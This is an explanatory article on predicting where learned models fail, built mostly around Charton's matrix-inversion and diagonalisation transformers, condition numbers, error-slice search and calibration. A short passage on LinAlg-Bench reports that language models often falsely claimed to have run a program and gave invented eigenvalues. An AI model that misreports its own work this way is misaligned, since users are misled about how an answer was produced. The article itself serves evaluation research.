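# Predicting where a learned model fails from properties of the problem and its solution, and what this offers for evaluation

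## What it means to predict a failure

Failure prediction means estimating whether a trained model will answer a particular problem correctly, using measurable properties of the problem, its correct answer or the model's output. It supplements ordinary evaluation, in which a tester gives the model a few thousand problems, grades the answers and reports the percentage that were correct. A score of 90% means that the model got one problem in ten wrong, but it doesn't identify which ones. Prediction is most useful when errors cluster on problems that share some property, as they often do. Someone who works mostly on such problems will find the model much less accurate than its average score suggests.

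The clearest examples come from small models that do numerical computation, because anyone can generate unlimited new problems and calculate the right answers by conventional means. In *What is my math transformer doing?*, Charton (2022) gave a small neural network 50,000 five-by-five matrices to invert. (The inverse of a matrix M is the matrix that, multiplied by M, gives the identity matrix, the matrix counterpart of the number 1.) The network got 89.0% of them right. For 98.0% of the matrices, the condition number alone correctly predicted whether the network would succeed or fail. Numerical analysts have used this quantity since the 1940s, and Charton could compute it from each matrix without running the network.

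### Instances, failures and tolerance

An *instance* is one concrete problem for a model, such as one matrix to invert or one question to answer. A *failure* is an output that does not meet the stated test of correctness for its instance. A model's numerical answers are almost never exactly right, so someone has to choose a *tolerance*, the largest relative error at which a numerical answer still counts as correct.

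Charton's models are transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and produces another sequence one token at a time, so matrices must first be converted into sequences. In *Linear algebra with transformers*, Charton (2021) rounded every number to three significant digits and tried four ways of writing it as tokens. In the longest, 3.14 becomes five tokens: one for the plus sign, one for each digit and one for the exponent (314 times 10 to the power −2). A five-by-five matrix then takes 127 tokens, two for its dimensions and 125 for its entries. The network learns only from examples, without a formula for the inverse or a method for finding one. A program draws a random matrix, an ordinary linear-algebra package computes the answer, and training adjusts the network's parameters to make the tokens of that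 answer more probable. After millions of examples, the network can produce answers for matrices outside its training data.

Charton usually counts an output P as correct if ‖P − O‖ < τ‖O‖, where O is the correct answer, τ is the tolerance and the double bars stand for the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The score depends heavily on τ. One model that computed the eigenvalues of eight-by-eight symmetric matrices (the factors by which such a matrix stretches vectors in certain directions) scored 100% at a tolerance of 5%, 99.2% at 2%, 84.7% at 1% and 31.1% at 0.5%. Part of the drop at the strict end comes from rounding, since an error of 0.5% is about the best possible with three-digit entries.

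The form of the test can matter as much as the tolerance. The 89.0% for inversion comes from multiplying the model's answer by M and checking that the product is within 5% of the identity. If the test instead measures the answer's distance from the true inverse, also with a 5% tolerance, Charton reports 98.2% for the same model, and about 84% of the earlier failures become successes. A predictor of failure is therefore always specific to a test, and a good one for the product test would raise many false alarms on the distance test.

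### What a prediction needs

Properties that predict failure differ in what is needed to compute them. An *input feature* is a measurable property of the problem alone, so it can be computed before the model runs. A *solution feature* is a measurable property of the correct answer or the steps that lead to it, and can be computed only if the answer is already known. An *output check* is a property of the model's own answer, so computing it requires running the model but not knowing the correct answer.

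The condition number is the standard example of an input feature. A matrix stretches or shrinks vectors, usually by different factors in different directions. The largest and smallest of these factors are the matrix's largest and smallest singular values, and the condition number is the largest divided by the smallest. The two-by-two matrix diag(1, 1), which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, leaves every vector unchanged, so its condition number is 1, the lowest possible. The matrix diag(1, 0.01) leaves the first coordinate unchanged and shrinks the second a hundredfold, so its condition number is 100.

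The matrix diag(1, 0.01) shrinks the second coordinate by a factor of 100, so inverting it multiplies that coordinate, and any error in it, by 100. Suppose the task is to find the vector that this matrix maps to (1, 0). The answer is (1, 0). If an error of 0.1% changes the target to (1, 0.001), the answer becomes (1, 0.1), which is off by 10%. The relative error has grown by a factor of 100. The condition number is the largest factor by which a matrix can magnify relative error in this way. With diag(1, 1), relative errors do not grow.

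The general formula is κ(A) = ‖A‖·‖A⁻¹‖, the size of the matrix times the size of its inverse. By convention, a matrix with no inverse has an infinite condition number. *Who Invented the Matrix Condition Number?* (Higham, 2019) traces both the formula and the name to Alan Turing's 1948 paper *Rounding-Off Errors in Matrix Processes*. Turing illustrated the idea with a pair much like the one above, a rotation matrix and the same matrix with its first row divided by 100. Their singular-value ratios are 1 and 100.

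In the inversion experiment, the matrices the model inverted correctly had an average condition number of 15.8, while those it failed on averaged 640.5. A standard inequality explains why a large condition number raises the risk of failing the product test. Charton acknowledges that predicting failure has little practical value in linear algebra, where a few matrix multiplications can check any answer, but he sees more use for it in areas such as theorem proving.

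Solution features are sometimes more informative than problem features, but they are harder to obtain. In the satisfiability problem, the task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. In *Understanding the Empirical Hardness of NP-Complete Problems*, Leyton-Brown, Hoos and colleagues predicted how long solver programs take on such formulas, and got better predictions by fitting satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas separately. A solver can stop at the first assignment that works, but to show that none exists it has to rule out all of them. Since satisfiability isn't known until the solver finishes, they trained a classifier to guess it from input features and used the guess to choose the running-time predictor, which brought a modest improvement. An evaluator with an answer key can use the solution feature directly, whereas a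 user with a new problem has to guess it.

Some quantities belong to two of these categories. A matrix and its inverse have the same condition number, so in matrix inversion the condition number is a property of both the problem and the correct answer.

Output checks can separate failures from correct answers very accurately. Charton also trained a transformer to diagonalise symmetric matrices, which involves finding a matrix H whose columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1. A correct H has a condition number of exactly 1, so a higher value suggests an error. In Charton's test, the condition number of the model's H was below 1.045 for 99.94% of the correct answers and above 1.045 for 96.7% of the failures.

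However, an answer can pass a check and still be inaccurate. In *Some Comments from a Numerical Analyst*, Wilkinson (1970) recalled solving twelve simultaneous equations on a desk calculator during the Second World War. Leading zeros in the last reduced equation persuaded him that the answers could have at most six correct figures. Yet when he substituted them into the original equations, the two sides agreed to ten figures in all twelve. Later, at the National Physical Laboratory, he and three colleagues, including Turing, solved a system of eighteen equations and found the same close agreement. A refinement step convinced them that their first solution had been correct to almost six figures. Charton's inversion model has the opposite problem, since most of its failed answers are close to the true inverse but do not pass the substitution test.

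### From graded outputs to a predictor

The procedure for predicting where a learned model fails is older than the models it is now applied to. In *Empirical Hardness Models*, Leyton-Brown, Nudelman and Shoham describe five steps for predicting an algorithm's running time: choose an algorithm, choose a distribution of instances, identify features, collect data, then fit a predictor and evaluate it on held-out instances. For a learned model, the predictor's target is success or failure instead of running time.

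A failure predictor is built from graded outputs, one record per instance. Failures are usually scarce. A thousand instances at 90% accuracy yield only about a hundred, which must be split between fitting and testing. The data must also include the successes. *Towards Automated Error Analysis* (2022) warns that people who inspect errors by hand may mistake a feature for the root cause when it is just as common among the correct answers. The source of the instances also matters. Turing observed that random matrices are only slightly ill-conditioned, while many practical problems produce badly conditioned ones, such as fitting a fourth-degree polynomial to 25 measurements from one small region. A tester who samples random matrices may therefore collect few of the badly conditioned matrices that users with such problems will submit.

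The next step is to choose candidate features. Theory may suggest some, and may also show that a plausible one is misleading. For example, a matrix's determinant (the factor by which it changes areas or volumes) is an unreliable guide to whether the matrix is ill-conditioned, although a common belief in Turing's day was that ill-conditioned matrices are the ones with small determinants. Turing agreed that the two tend to go together, but he listed four matrices, each with a determinant of 0.01, whose condition numbers by one of his measures ranged from 4.77 to 232. Where theory offers less guidance, researchers often include every promising feature and let the fitting procedure select among them. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) uses 138 features for SAT alone.

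The tester can then sort the instances by the feature, cut them into bins and plot the share of correct answers in each bin. Condition numbers run from 1 into the thousands, so a logarithmic axis suits them. A flat line means the feature is useless on its own. It also helps to look at the individual points, because averages can hide wide variation. For random SAT formulas, mean running time peaks where the ratio of clauses to variables is about 4.26, but Leyton-Brown and colleagues found that times for single formulas at that ratio still differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

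The shape of the plot guides the choice of rule. If accuracy drops sharply, a threshold is enough, such as Charton's "expect success when the condition number is below 62". If accuracy declines gradually, a logistic curve fits better. It gives the predicted probability of success as p = 1/(1 + e^−(a + bx)), where x is the feature and a and b are fitted to the data. With several features, a decision tree can make the prediction through a series of yes-or-no tests. *Detecting algorithmic bias in medical-AI models using trees* (2023) lists several systems that use trees for failure analysis, including Pandora, by Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz, and gives readability as the main attraction of trees.

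Finally, the tester applies the fitted rule to instances not used in the fitting, because a flexible rule can reproduce the accidents of its own data. The test is *in-distribution* if the new instances come from the same source as the old ones, and *out-of-distribution*, which is usually harder, if they come from a different source. Leyton-Brown and colleagues ran a mild out-of-distribution test. They fitted a decision tree with two questions to SAT formulas of 100 variables, all at the critical ratio, and used it to predict whether formulas of up to 600 variables were satisfiable. Its accuracy stayed above 65%, compared with 50% for random guessing, and showed no sign of decline as the formulas grew.

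### Searching for groups with high error

A program can search for the groups on which a model performs poorly when nobody has a theory of where it fails. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes Slice Finder, which searches for slices, or sets of instances that share a few feature values. In the paper's example, a model predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its average loss, a penalty that grows with the model's errors, was 0.35 overall, 0.41 for men, 0.22 for women and 0.56 for people with doctorates. Slice Finder finds slices either by fitting a decision tree to the misclassified instances or by trying combinations of conditions, starting with the simplest. It ranks large slices with short descriptions first.

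It compares each candidate slice with the rest of the data. A significance test checks whether chance could explain the slice's higher loss, and an effect size measures the gap in standard deviations of the loss. The doctorate slice has an effect size of 0.33, where by the usual rule of thumb 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Although its loss is 60% above the average, most of the variation in loss is within the two groups rather than between them.

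A search like this will also flag groups on which the model does not really perform badly. At the usual 5% significance level, eight independent tests have a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of at least one false alarm, and a slice search may run thousands of tests. Chung and colleagues use a statistical procedure that limits the expected share of false discoveries. Confirming each slice on fresh instances is a cruder safeguard, but a good one where instances are easy to obtain.

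The usual definition of an error slice is a group whose average error exceeds the overall average by more than some threshold. *GH-ESD* (2025), a method for vision models, drops this all-or-nothing membership on the grounds that it is sensitive to noise. It scores how strongly each case matches a description and looks for descriptions where error rises steadily with the match, which is close to plotting accuracy against a feature. *CB-SLICE* (2026) prioritizes slices whose members fail in the same way, even if this produces more and smaller slices. In its example, a broad slice of blond men may hide one problem with young men and another with rosy-cheeked men. That priority seems right for diagnosis, although small slices are also the most likely to be flukes.

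### Judging the finished predictor

Whether a failure predictor with 90% accuracy is useful depends on the *base rate*, here the share of instances on which the model succeeds. If the model is right on 90% of instances, a predictor that always forecasts success is also 90% accurate, but it is useless because it never flags a failure.

Charton's inversion rule easily meets this standard. Always forecasting success would have been right for 89.0% of the matrices, while the threshold of 62 was right for 98.0%. Charton's percentages imply that the model failed on about 5,500 of 50,000 matrices. The threshold flagged about 4,940 of these failures, missed about 560, and raised about 445 false alarms among the 44,500 successes. About 92% of the flagged matrices were therefore real failures, compared with 11% of all matrices.

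A complex predictor should also beat the best simple one. For SAT formulas with varying ratios of clauses to variables, Leyton-Brown and colleagues could predict satisfiability with 96% accuracy just by checking whether the ratio was below 4.26. Their trained classifier reached 98%, which halves the errors, but the ratio alone accounted for most of the accuracy. The classifier's 86% accuracy on formulas that all had this critical ratio is arguably more impressive, because the simple rule can't distinguish between those formulas.

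Accuracy also depends on the threshold, and different users will want different thresholds. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require choosing one. It is the probability that a predictor ranks a random failure as riskier than a random success, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A predictor that always forecasts success gives every instance the same risk and scores 0.5. Charton's threshold, used as a yes-or-no prediction, scores about 0.94.

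A predictor can rank instances well and still give inaccurate probabilities. If it gives every success a 99% chance of succeeding and every failure a 98% chance, its AUROC is 1, but anyone relying on its probabilities would trust the model even on the instances where it fails. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so among instances with a forecast of 70%, about 70% should succeed. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts the forecasts into bins and averages the gaps between each bin's mean forecast and its actual success rate, weighting each bin by the number of forecasts in it. It should be reported with AUROC because a predictor can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing successes from failures, as when it forecasts 90% for every instance and the model is 90% accurate. The same measures apply when the predictor is an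 assessor, a trained model that estimates another model's chance of success on each instance.

### Older relatives

Most of these ideas predate neural networks. Turing distinguished error estimates made after a calculation, to learn how accurate the result is, from estimates made while planning it. His distinction resembles the one between output checks and input features, and his after-the-fact estimate for an inverse starts from the same product that Charton uses for grading. Hardware could also supply a check. Higham repeats a story about an equation-solving machine of the 1930s that gave "a very sharp whistle" when ill-conditioned equations kept it from settling. Backward error analysis explains Wilkinson's puzzle about the ten agreeing figures. It treats a computed answer as the exact answer to a slightly different problem and measures how different that problem is. Hammarling and Higham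 show that Wilkinson recognised the general method only later, while computing eigenvalues on an early computer. He credited the first such analysis to von Neumann and Goldstine's 1947 work.

The idea also has roots in the study of algorithms. John Rice, who in 1966 worked out how to define a condition number for a wide class of problems, proposed in 1976 that features of an instance could predict which of several algorithms would do best on it. Leyton-Brown and colleagues followed this approach in modeling running time, and they stress that such a model describes one algorithm and may not carry over to another. Smith-Miles and Muñoz, in *Instance Space Analysis for Algorithm Testing*, extend Rice's scheme by using features to project instances onto a plane. They then mark each algorithm's "footprint", the region where the evidence suggests it performs well. Their argument against reporting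 only averages also applies to learned models, and *instancespace* (2025), a software package for the method, cites uses from autonomous driving to sports timetabling. The quality of such a map depends on its features. *Graph Instance Landscapes* (2026) ran four shortest-path algorithms on graphs that a feature-based clustering had put in the same group, and found that mild changes to the graphs could still alter performance, by an amount that depended on the algorithm.

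## The view that failures follow the mathematics of the problem

Some problems magnify small errors, so a solver that is slightly wrong everywhere will be badly wrong on those problems, whether it is a neural network or a library routine. Charton's 2021 paper on linear algebra makes the strongest form of this argument about matrix inversion. It attributes the model's failures to mathematical limits that "apply to every numerical algorithm", rather than to the architecture or the learning technique. This implies that the condition number determines where the model fails, and that any other algorithm would fail there too. Charton's data strongly support the first claim, but the second is true only in a restricted sense.

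### How a small error becomes a failure

Charton's best models for matrix inversion were encoder-decoder transformers, with a six-layer encoder that read the whole input and a one-layer decoder that wrote the answer token by token. They were small by the standards of language models. The inputs were five-by-five matrices with random entries between −10 and 10. The encoder read each rounded entry as a single token from a vocabulary of 30,000, and the decoder wrote each number as three tokens: a sign, a three-digit whole number and an exponent. Under the product test, an answer P for an input matrix M passes if PM is within 5% of the identity matrix.

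To see where the condition number comes in, write the model's answer as the true inverse plus an error, P = M⁻¹ + E. Multiplying by M gives PM = I + EM. The *residual*, the amount by which the product misses the identity, is therefore

PM − I = EM.

The size of a product is at most the product of the sizes, so ‖EM‖ ≤ ‖E‖·‖M‖. Let e = ‖E‖/‖M⁻¹‖ stand for the relative error of the answer. Then

‖PM − I‖ ≤ e · ‖M⁻¹‖ · ‖M‖ = e · κ(M).

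The residual is at most the relative error times the condition number. The condition number here uses sums of absolute values, and for matrices of a given size it stays within a constant factor of the singular-value ratio that Charton reports. Charton's test also divides the residual by the size of the identity matrix I, which equals the number of rows.

A large condition number makes failure possible but not certain, because the bound is an upper limit and many errors stay far below it. For example, M = diag(1, 0.01) has the inverse diag(1, 100). If a model gets one entry of the inverse wrong by 0.5, the error is about 0.5% relative to the whole inverse. If that entry is the lower-left one, the product has a 0.5 where it should have a 0. Dividing by 2, the size of the two-by-two identity, gives a residual of 25%, and the answer fails. If the same error is in the lower-right entry, multiplying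 by M shrinks it a hundredfold, so the residual is 0.25% and the answer passes.

An answer with a small residual must be close to the true inverse. Since P − M⁻¹ = (PM − I)M⁻¹, the relative error of the answer is at most ‖PM − I‖, whatever the condition number. The converse does not hold, because an answer close to the true inverse can still have a large residual.

### What the inversion tests found

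Charton ran the failure analysis twice, with the same architecture and freshly drawn matrices each time.

| | 2021 test | 2022 test |
|---|---|---|
| Matrices | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Correct by the product test | 89.6% | 89.0% |
| Within 5% of the true inverse | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Cut on the condition number | 51.5 | 62 |
| Successes below the cut | 98% | 99.0% |
| Failures above the cut | 98% | 89.8% |

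In the 2022 test, the successes' condition numbers had a standard deviation of only 13.3, so the failures' average of 640.5 was far outside the usual range for successes. Very few of the failed answers were far from the true inverse. Charton found that 99.6% of all answers were within 25% of it by the distance measure.

The two results in the bottom row of the table are compatible, although the older cut caught 98% of the failures and the newer one caught under 90%. If the two models behaved alike, raising the cut from a condition number of 51.5 to 62 missed additional failures amounting to about 0.9% of all matrices and removed about as many false alarms. In that case, answers between those two condition numbers were about as likely to pass as to fail, as one would expect near a boundary.

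That boundary is sharper than the bound requires. The model rarely succeeded on badly conditioned matrices or failed on well-conditioned ones, though the bound allows both. It could succeed on many badly conditioned matrices if its errors fell where M shrinks them, and fail on well-conditioned ones if its relative error varied a lot from matrix to matrix. Instead, the model seems to make relative errors of broadly similar size on most matrices, so the condition number largely determines whether it succeeds. Both sets of rates are for matrices with independent random entries, and accuracy on other kinds of matrix can be quite different. For matrices with such entries, a user could decide from the input alone which ones to solve by another method.

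### Would every algorithm fail on these matrices?

An ordinary linear-algebra library can invert nearly all of these matrices, and Charton used one to produce the reference answers. *Make the most of what you have* (2025), a work on randomized matrix algorithms, gives the standard error estimate for solving linear equations. A numerically stable algorithm has a relative error of roughly the condition number times the unit roundoff, which is the relative error a computer makes in storing one number. In the usual double precision the unit roundoff is about 10⁻¹⁶, so a condition number of 640 leads to an error of around 10⁻¹³. Even if that error were multiplied by 640 again, it would easily pass a 5% test.

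The condition number κ multiplies the error in every algorithm, but the size of that error varies between algorithms. Rounding to three significant digits can change a number by up to 0.5%, which is tens of trillions of times the unit roundoff of double precision. With rounding this coarse, even a model that computes the solution exactly can fail when it writes out the answer. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1) has a condition number of 199, and its inverse has 50.2513 on the diagonal and −49.7487 elsewhere. A model that computed this inverse exactly but wrote it to three digits would answer 50.3 and −49.7, which are within 0.1% of the true values. Multiplying the matrix by this answer gives a top-left entry of 50.3 − 49.7 × 0.99 = 1.097 instead of 1. The other three entries are also off by 0.097, and the residual is 19%.

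The failure comes from subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which *Quickhull is Usually Forward Stable* (2025), a paper on a geometric algorithm, calls a classic example of an ill-conditioned problem. Training pushes the model towards the correctly rounded answer, which fails. The answer 50.2 and −49.7 passes with a residual of 0.5%, even though it is very slightly further from the true inverse.

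By contrast, diag(1, 0.01) has a condition number of 100, but rounding does no harm because M shrinks errors in the large entry of the inverse, where a rounding error would be largest. Two matrices with similar condition numbers can therefore behave very differently under the same kind of error, which may partly explain why the cut at 62 is not perfect.

One version of Charton's claim does hold for every algorithm. If the entries of M are rounded measurements, an entry of 0.990 could stand for anything from 0.9895 to 0.9905. If both off-diagonal entries in the last example share this uncertain value, the top-left entry of the inverse could be anywhere from 47.9 to 52.9. Computing the answer to more digits would not narrow that range, because the information is missing from the input.

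In *What Inverse Problems Can Be Solved Using Neural Networks?*, Leonov and Lukyanenko (2026) apply this view to inverse problems, where the task is to recover a cause x from a measured effect y. Such a problem is *ill-posed* if the error in x need not vanish as the error in y does. Bakushinsky's veto is an older theorem that no method can guarantee a stable solution to an ill-posed problem without explicitly using the noise level of the data. Standard networks don't use it, so Leonov and Lukyanenko conclude that these networks can solve only problems that are stable, at least on some restricted set of solutions.

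A standard network is a continuous function, so it gives almost identical outputs for two almost identical inputs. If the correct answers to those inputs are far apart, the network must be far off on at least one of them. More training data, a different architecture or the usual penalties on large weights cannot change that. The same limit applies to classical methods, so it comes from the problem rather than from neural networks. Inverting a matrix is not strictly an ill-posed problem, because an invertible matrix has a finite condition number, but it comes close when the matrix is nearly singular. The proposed remedy is to build the training set with a classical method that takes account of the noise level.

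*Rethinking Neural-based Matrix Inversion* (Ji, Wu and Xi, 2025) proves a different limit, which is specific to networks. Near a singular matrix, one with no inverse, the entries of the inverse grow without bound. But the outputs of most common network types, including transformers, stay bounded as long as the inputs do. For example, a network whose output never exceeds 1,000 for inputs between 0 and 1 cannot approximate 1/x when x is a millionth. The paper therefore recommends keeping matrices close to singular ones out of the training set. This is nearly the same as excluding matrices with a high condition number κ, because 1/κ is the distance from M to the nearest singular matrix, relative to the size of M. The theorem doesn't apply to library routines, because they can divide. It also doesn't exactly fit Charton's models, which write exponents as tokens and have tokens for numbers as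 large as 10¹⁰⁰.

Charton's comparisons show how much the design of the model contributes to its failures. With the five-token number format, accuracy on inversion was 73.6%. With the three-token format, it was between 76.9% and 80.4%, depending on the number of attention heads and layers. A model with more attention heads and the mixed format used in the failure analysis reached 90.0%. The matrices all came from the same distribution, so better design removed well over half of the first model's failures. Charton also suggests training on more ill-conditioned matrices and with higher precision, neither of which would help if the limits were absolute. In a later experiment with symmetric matrices, however, training sets with larger condition numbers did not produce models that generalised better.

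The effect of the architecture is easier to isolate on well-conditioned problems. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to solve small systems of equations whose matrices they had rescaled to a condition number of 5. Even the deepest models stalled at a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁸, almost a million times worse than gradient descent, a standard iterative method. Going from 32 to 64 layers barely helped. They attribute much of this to the transformer's difficulty with precise multiplication, and they prove that a single layer of standard attention cannot exactly square a number. Using architectures built from multiplications and a more precise training procedure, they then trained models to carry out individual steps of gradient descent. Repeating those steps on the same kind of problem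 brought the error down to about 10⁻¹³.

For some learned solvers, poor conditioning mostly means that more steps are needed. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained a simplified transformer to fill in the missing block of a matrix. From its weights they extracted an iterative method that runs one step per layer, and each step makes the matrix better conditioned. The number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of the condition number. With the step size from their proof, nine steps are enough to bring a condition number of 62 below 2, and fifteen are enough for 640. A model of this kind with ten layers would handle the first matrix much better than the second, and its failures would line up with the condition number, as they do in Charton's work. A few more layers would raise the condition number at which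 the model starts to fail, so that threshold depends on the solver even though the condition number itself is a property of the problem.

### Diagonalisation

Charton's other main case is diagonalising symmetric matrices. Given a symmetric five-by-five matrix M, the model must produce the eigenvalues and a matrix H whose perpendicular columns are the eigenvectors, the directions in which M only stretches or shrinks. If H is correct, HᵀMH (where Hᵀ is H with rows and columns swapped) is a diagonal matrix of the eigenvalues. An answer passes if HᵀMH is within 5% of that diagonal matrix. The model passed on 92.0% of 50,000 matrices.

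Most of the failed answers were right in nearly every other respect. Across the whole test set, the eigenvalues were within 1% of the truth for 99.9% of matrices, and for 98.9%, every row and column of H had a length within 1% of 1. Weaker models had learned the same properties. A model that Charton stopped halfway through training passed only 70% of the time but got the eigenvalues within 1% for 99.6% of matrices. The share was the same on six-by-six matrices, where accuracy fell to 43%.

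The model failed because the columns of H were not quite perpendicular. Even a small tilt can cause a failure. Suppose a two-by-two matrix has eigenvalues 10 and 1, and the model gets the first eigenvector exactly right but tilts the second towards it by 0.05 radians, about 3 degrees. The two off-diagonal entries of HᵀMH should be 0, but each becomes 10 × sin(0.05), or about 0.5. They add up to about 1, and the eigenvalues add up to 11, so the error is about 9%. In Charton's test, 99.5% of correct answers had all the angles between successive rows and columns within 0.03 radians of a right angle, whereas 90% of failures had at least one angle further off.

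The condition number of H summarizes these angles in one number. If two columns of length 1 are θ radians short of perpendicular, their matrix has condition number √((1 + sin θ)/(1 − sin θ)), which is about 1 + θ when θ is small. Charton's cut at 1.045 therefore corresponds to a single pair of columns about 2.5 degrees short of perpendicular. The condition number averaged 1.01 for correct answers and 1.28 for failures. The rule classified 99.94% of correct answers and 96.7% of failures correctly. Since 92.0% of the answers were correct, these rates imply an overall accuracy of about 99.7%, but the paper reports 99.3%. The 2021 study, which used 10,000 matrices, found nearly the same boundary, with 98% of correct answers below 1.035 and 98% of failures above 1.04.

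Unlike the condition number in the inversion experiment, this check is computed from the model's output, and it misses some kinds of error. The identity matrix has a condition number of 1, so a model that always answered H = I would pass the check for every M. A model that rotated all its eigenvectors together would also pass, because they would stay perpendicular while pointing in the wrong directions. The check works so well because this particular model rarely makes errors of that kind.

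Diagonalisation only partly supports the view that failures follow from the mathematics of the problem. A small change to a symmetric matrix never moves its eigenvalues by more than the size of the change, but it can rotate the eigenvectors a lot if two eigenvalues are close together. One would therefore expect eigenvalues to be easier to learn than eigenvectors. The gap between neighbouring eigenvalues would also be a natural input feature for predicting failures, though neither of Charton's failure analyses uses it. But standard algorithms return eigenvectors that are perpendicular to nearly full machine precision even when eigenvalues almost coincide. The mathematics therefore does not force Charton's model to lose this property, even though it can describe the loss.

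Charton concludes more broadly that mathematical transformers in doubt stay "roughly right" instead of inventing absurd answers, but language models do not reliably do this. *LinAlg-Bench* (Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq, 2026) tested ten language models, without access to software, on 660 problems about matrices from three-by-three to five-by-five. Almost none of the answers for the eigenvalues of five-by-five matrices were correct, and many responses falsely described running a program. Agarwal and colleagues looked closely at 20 responses that they classed as ungrounded guesses. In 45% of them the invented eigenvalues added up to the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, as true eigenvalues must, and in 85% they were within a limit on their size. These properties are much weaker than the ones Charton found. It is easy to make five numbers add up to a given total by inventing four and adjusting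 the fifth, whereas Charton's model got all five eigenvalues nearly right.

### How much depends on the choice of test

Since at least 84% of the failed inverses were within 5% of the true inverse, one could reasonably object that the product test created most of the failures. Training rewarded the model for reproducing the inverse, but Charton graded it on a more demanding test. The order of multiplication can also change whether an answer passes. The true inverse satisfies both PM = I and MP = I, but an approximate inverse may come close to satisfying only one of them. In the example with diag(1, 0.01), the error in the lower-left entry gave a residual of 25%. If the tester computes MP instead of PM, the same answer has a residual of 0.25% and passes.

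Accuracy on diagonalisation is just as sensitive to the choice of test. A tester can check whether H turns M into a diagonal matrix, or whether the predicted eigenvalues and eigenvectors multiply back together to give M. In the 2021 study, switching from the first check to the second raised accuracy only from 91.1% to 95.7% at 5% tolerance, but from 1.4% to 73.0% at 0.5% tolerance. Scores also depend on how the size of the error is measured. On the eigenvalues of ten-by-ten matrices, Charton's models scored close to 100% from early in training under a measure based on squares, which gives most weight to the largest eigenvalues. Their scores stayed very low under the sum of absolute values, even after 300 million examples.

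The objection shows that the 11% failure rate depends on the choice of test as well as on the model. The failures still matter, because the product test measures an error that some users would care about. Suppose someone knows b = Mx and wants to recover x. Multiplying b by the model's answer P gives PMx = x + EMx, so the error in the recovered x is the residual EM applied to x. With the faulty inverse from the example and x = (1, 0), the result is (1, 0.5), even though P is within 0.5% of the true inverse. The distance test is better suited to someone who needs only the entries of the inverse, and 1.8% of the answers still fail it. Charton does not report the condition numbers of those matrices, so we don't know how well condition number would predict failure on the distance test.

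With other learned solvers, a small residual can hide a large error. Physics-informed neural networks are trained to minimise the residual of a differential equation, and sometimes the residual converges while the solution remains badly wrong. Researchers had usually blamed this on a difficult optimisation landscape. *FP64 is All You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traced it to arithmetic precision, because in single precision the optimiser stopped too early. Switching to double precision removed the failures in their experiments. When failures cluster on a certain kind of problem, then, the problem itself is not necessarily the cause.

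### Language models and engineering equations

Kodathala and Vunnam (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Solve Engineering Equations?*, tested six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 problems from seven fields of engineering. Engineers normally solve these problems by iteration, improving a guess until it satisfies the equation. In one condition, the models had to give a number directly. In a second, they wrote down the equation and a starting guess, and a conventional solver computed the answer. The average relative error was 100% for the direct answers and 25.7% with the solver.

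The direct errors averaged 5.098 in electronics, 0.080 in fluid mechanics, and between 0.22 and 0.46 in the other five fields. They exceeded 5.0 on about 15% of the problems. Kodathala and Vunnam identify three clusters of large errors: diode circuits, satellites in very elongated orbits, and gas problems with very small answers. They attribute all three to numerical sensitivity, which would extend Charton's result to language models, but this explanation fits only the orbit problems well.

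In the orbital problems, the task is to find the angle E that satisfies M = E − e sin E, where M measures the time since closest approach and e is the eccentricity, which is 0 for a circle and approaches 1 for a very long, thin ellipse. Near the closest approach, a 1% change in e changes E by up to e/(1 − e) per cent, which is about 0.1% when e is 0.1 and 9% when e is 0.9. The errors clustered at eccentricities above 0.7, where small mistakes in the calculation lead to larger ones in the answer.

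The explanation fails for the diode problems, which contribute the largest errors. The paper's reasoning is that small voltage errors become enormous because the current through a diode depends exponentially on its voltage. But the models had to find the voltage, which depends only logarithmically on the other quantities. In the paper's sample problem, a 5-volt source drives a diode through a 1,000-ohm resistor, and the answer is about 0.70 volts. Doubling the source to 10 volts raises the answer by only about 0.02 volts, so the problem is very well-conditioned. The exponential would matter if the test substituted the answer back into the equation, because a voltage 10% too high implies a current about fifteen times too large. However, the study grades answers by their distance from the correct voltage. Someone who answered 0.7 volts every time, the usual rule of thumb for silicon diodes,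 would rarely have been off by more than 50%, so the magnification of small errors does not explain average errors of 500%.

The gas problems have a simpler flaw. Kodathala and Vunnam rounded the reference answers to three decimal places, though some are around 0.001. If the true value is 0.0014 and the answer key has 0.001, a perfect response is given an error of 40%. This could also help explain why the conventional solver barely changed the average error in thermodynamics, which was 0.389 without it and 0.390 with it.

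The fluid mechanics results also count against the sensitivity explanation. The friction factor of a pipe, like the voltage of a diode, changes only slowly with the quantities it depends on, yet these two fields had the smallest and the largest errors. Kodathala and Vunnam suggest a different kind of explanation, that the models had learned friction tables and approximate formulas from their training data. The benchmark is public, so anyone could calculate a condition number for each problem and plot the models' errors against it, as Charton's analysis in effect did for matrices. This would require more precise reference answers than the benchmark now has.

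## The view that failures follow the procedure the model has learned

A model trained on examples may learn only part of a procedure, such as the part that handles the most common cases. When an instance needs the missing part, the model applies what it has learned anyway and produces a predictable wrong answer. If this view is right, an evaluator can predict which wrong matrix the inversion model will produce, whereas a high condition number indicates only that the model will probably get the inverse wrong. The clearest evidence comes from problems about whole numbers, where an answer is exactly right or wrong and evaluators don't need to choose a tolerance.

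### Greatest common divisors

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both, so the GCD of 160 and 120 is 40. In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2023) trained four-layer transformers to find the GCD of two numbers up to a million. Each model read the numbers as digits in a particular base, such as 10 (decimal) or 2 (binary). The base-10 model was right on 84.7% of random pairs. But when Charton tested it on equal numbers of pairs for each GCD from 1 to 100, it correctly predicted only 13 of the 100 values. It still scored well on random pairs because small GCDs are common, with about 61% of random pairs having a GCD of 1.

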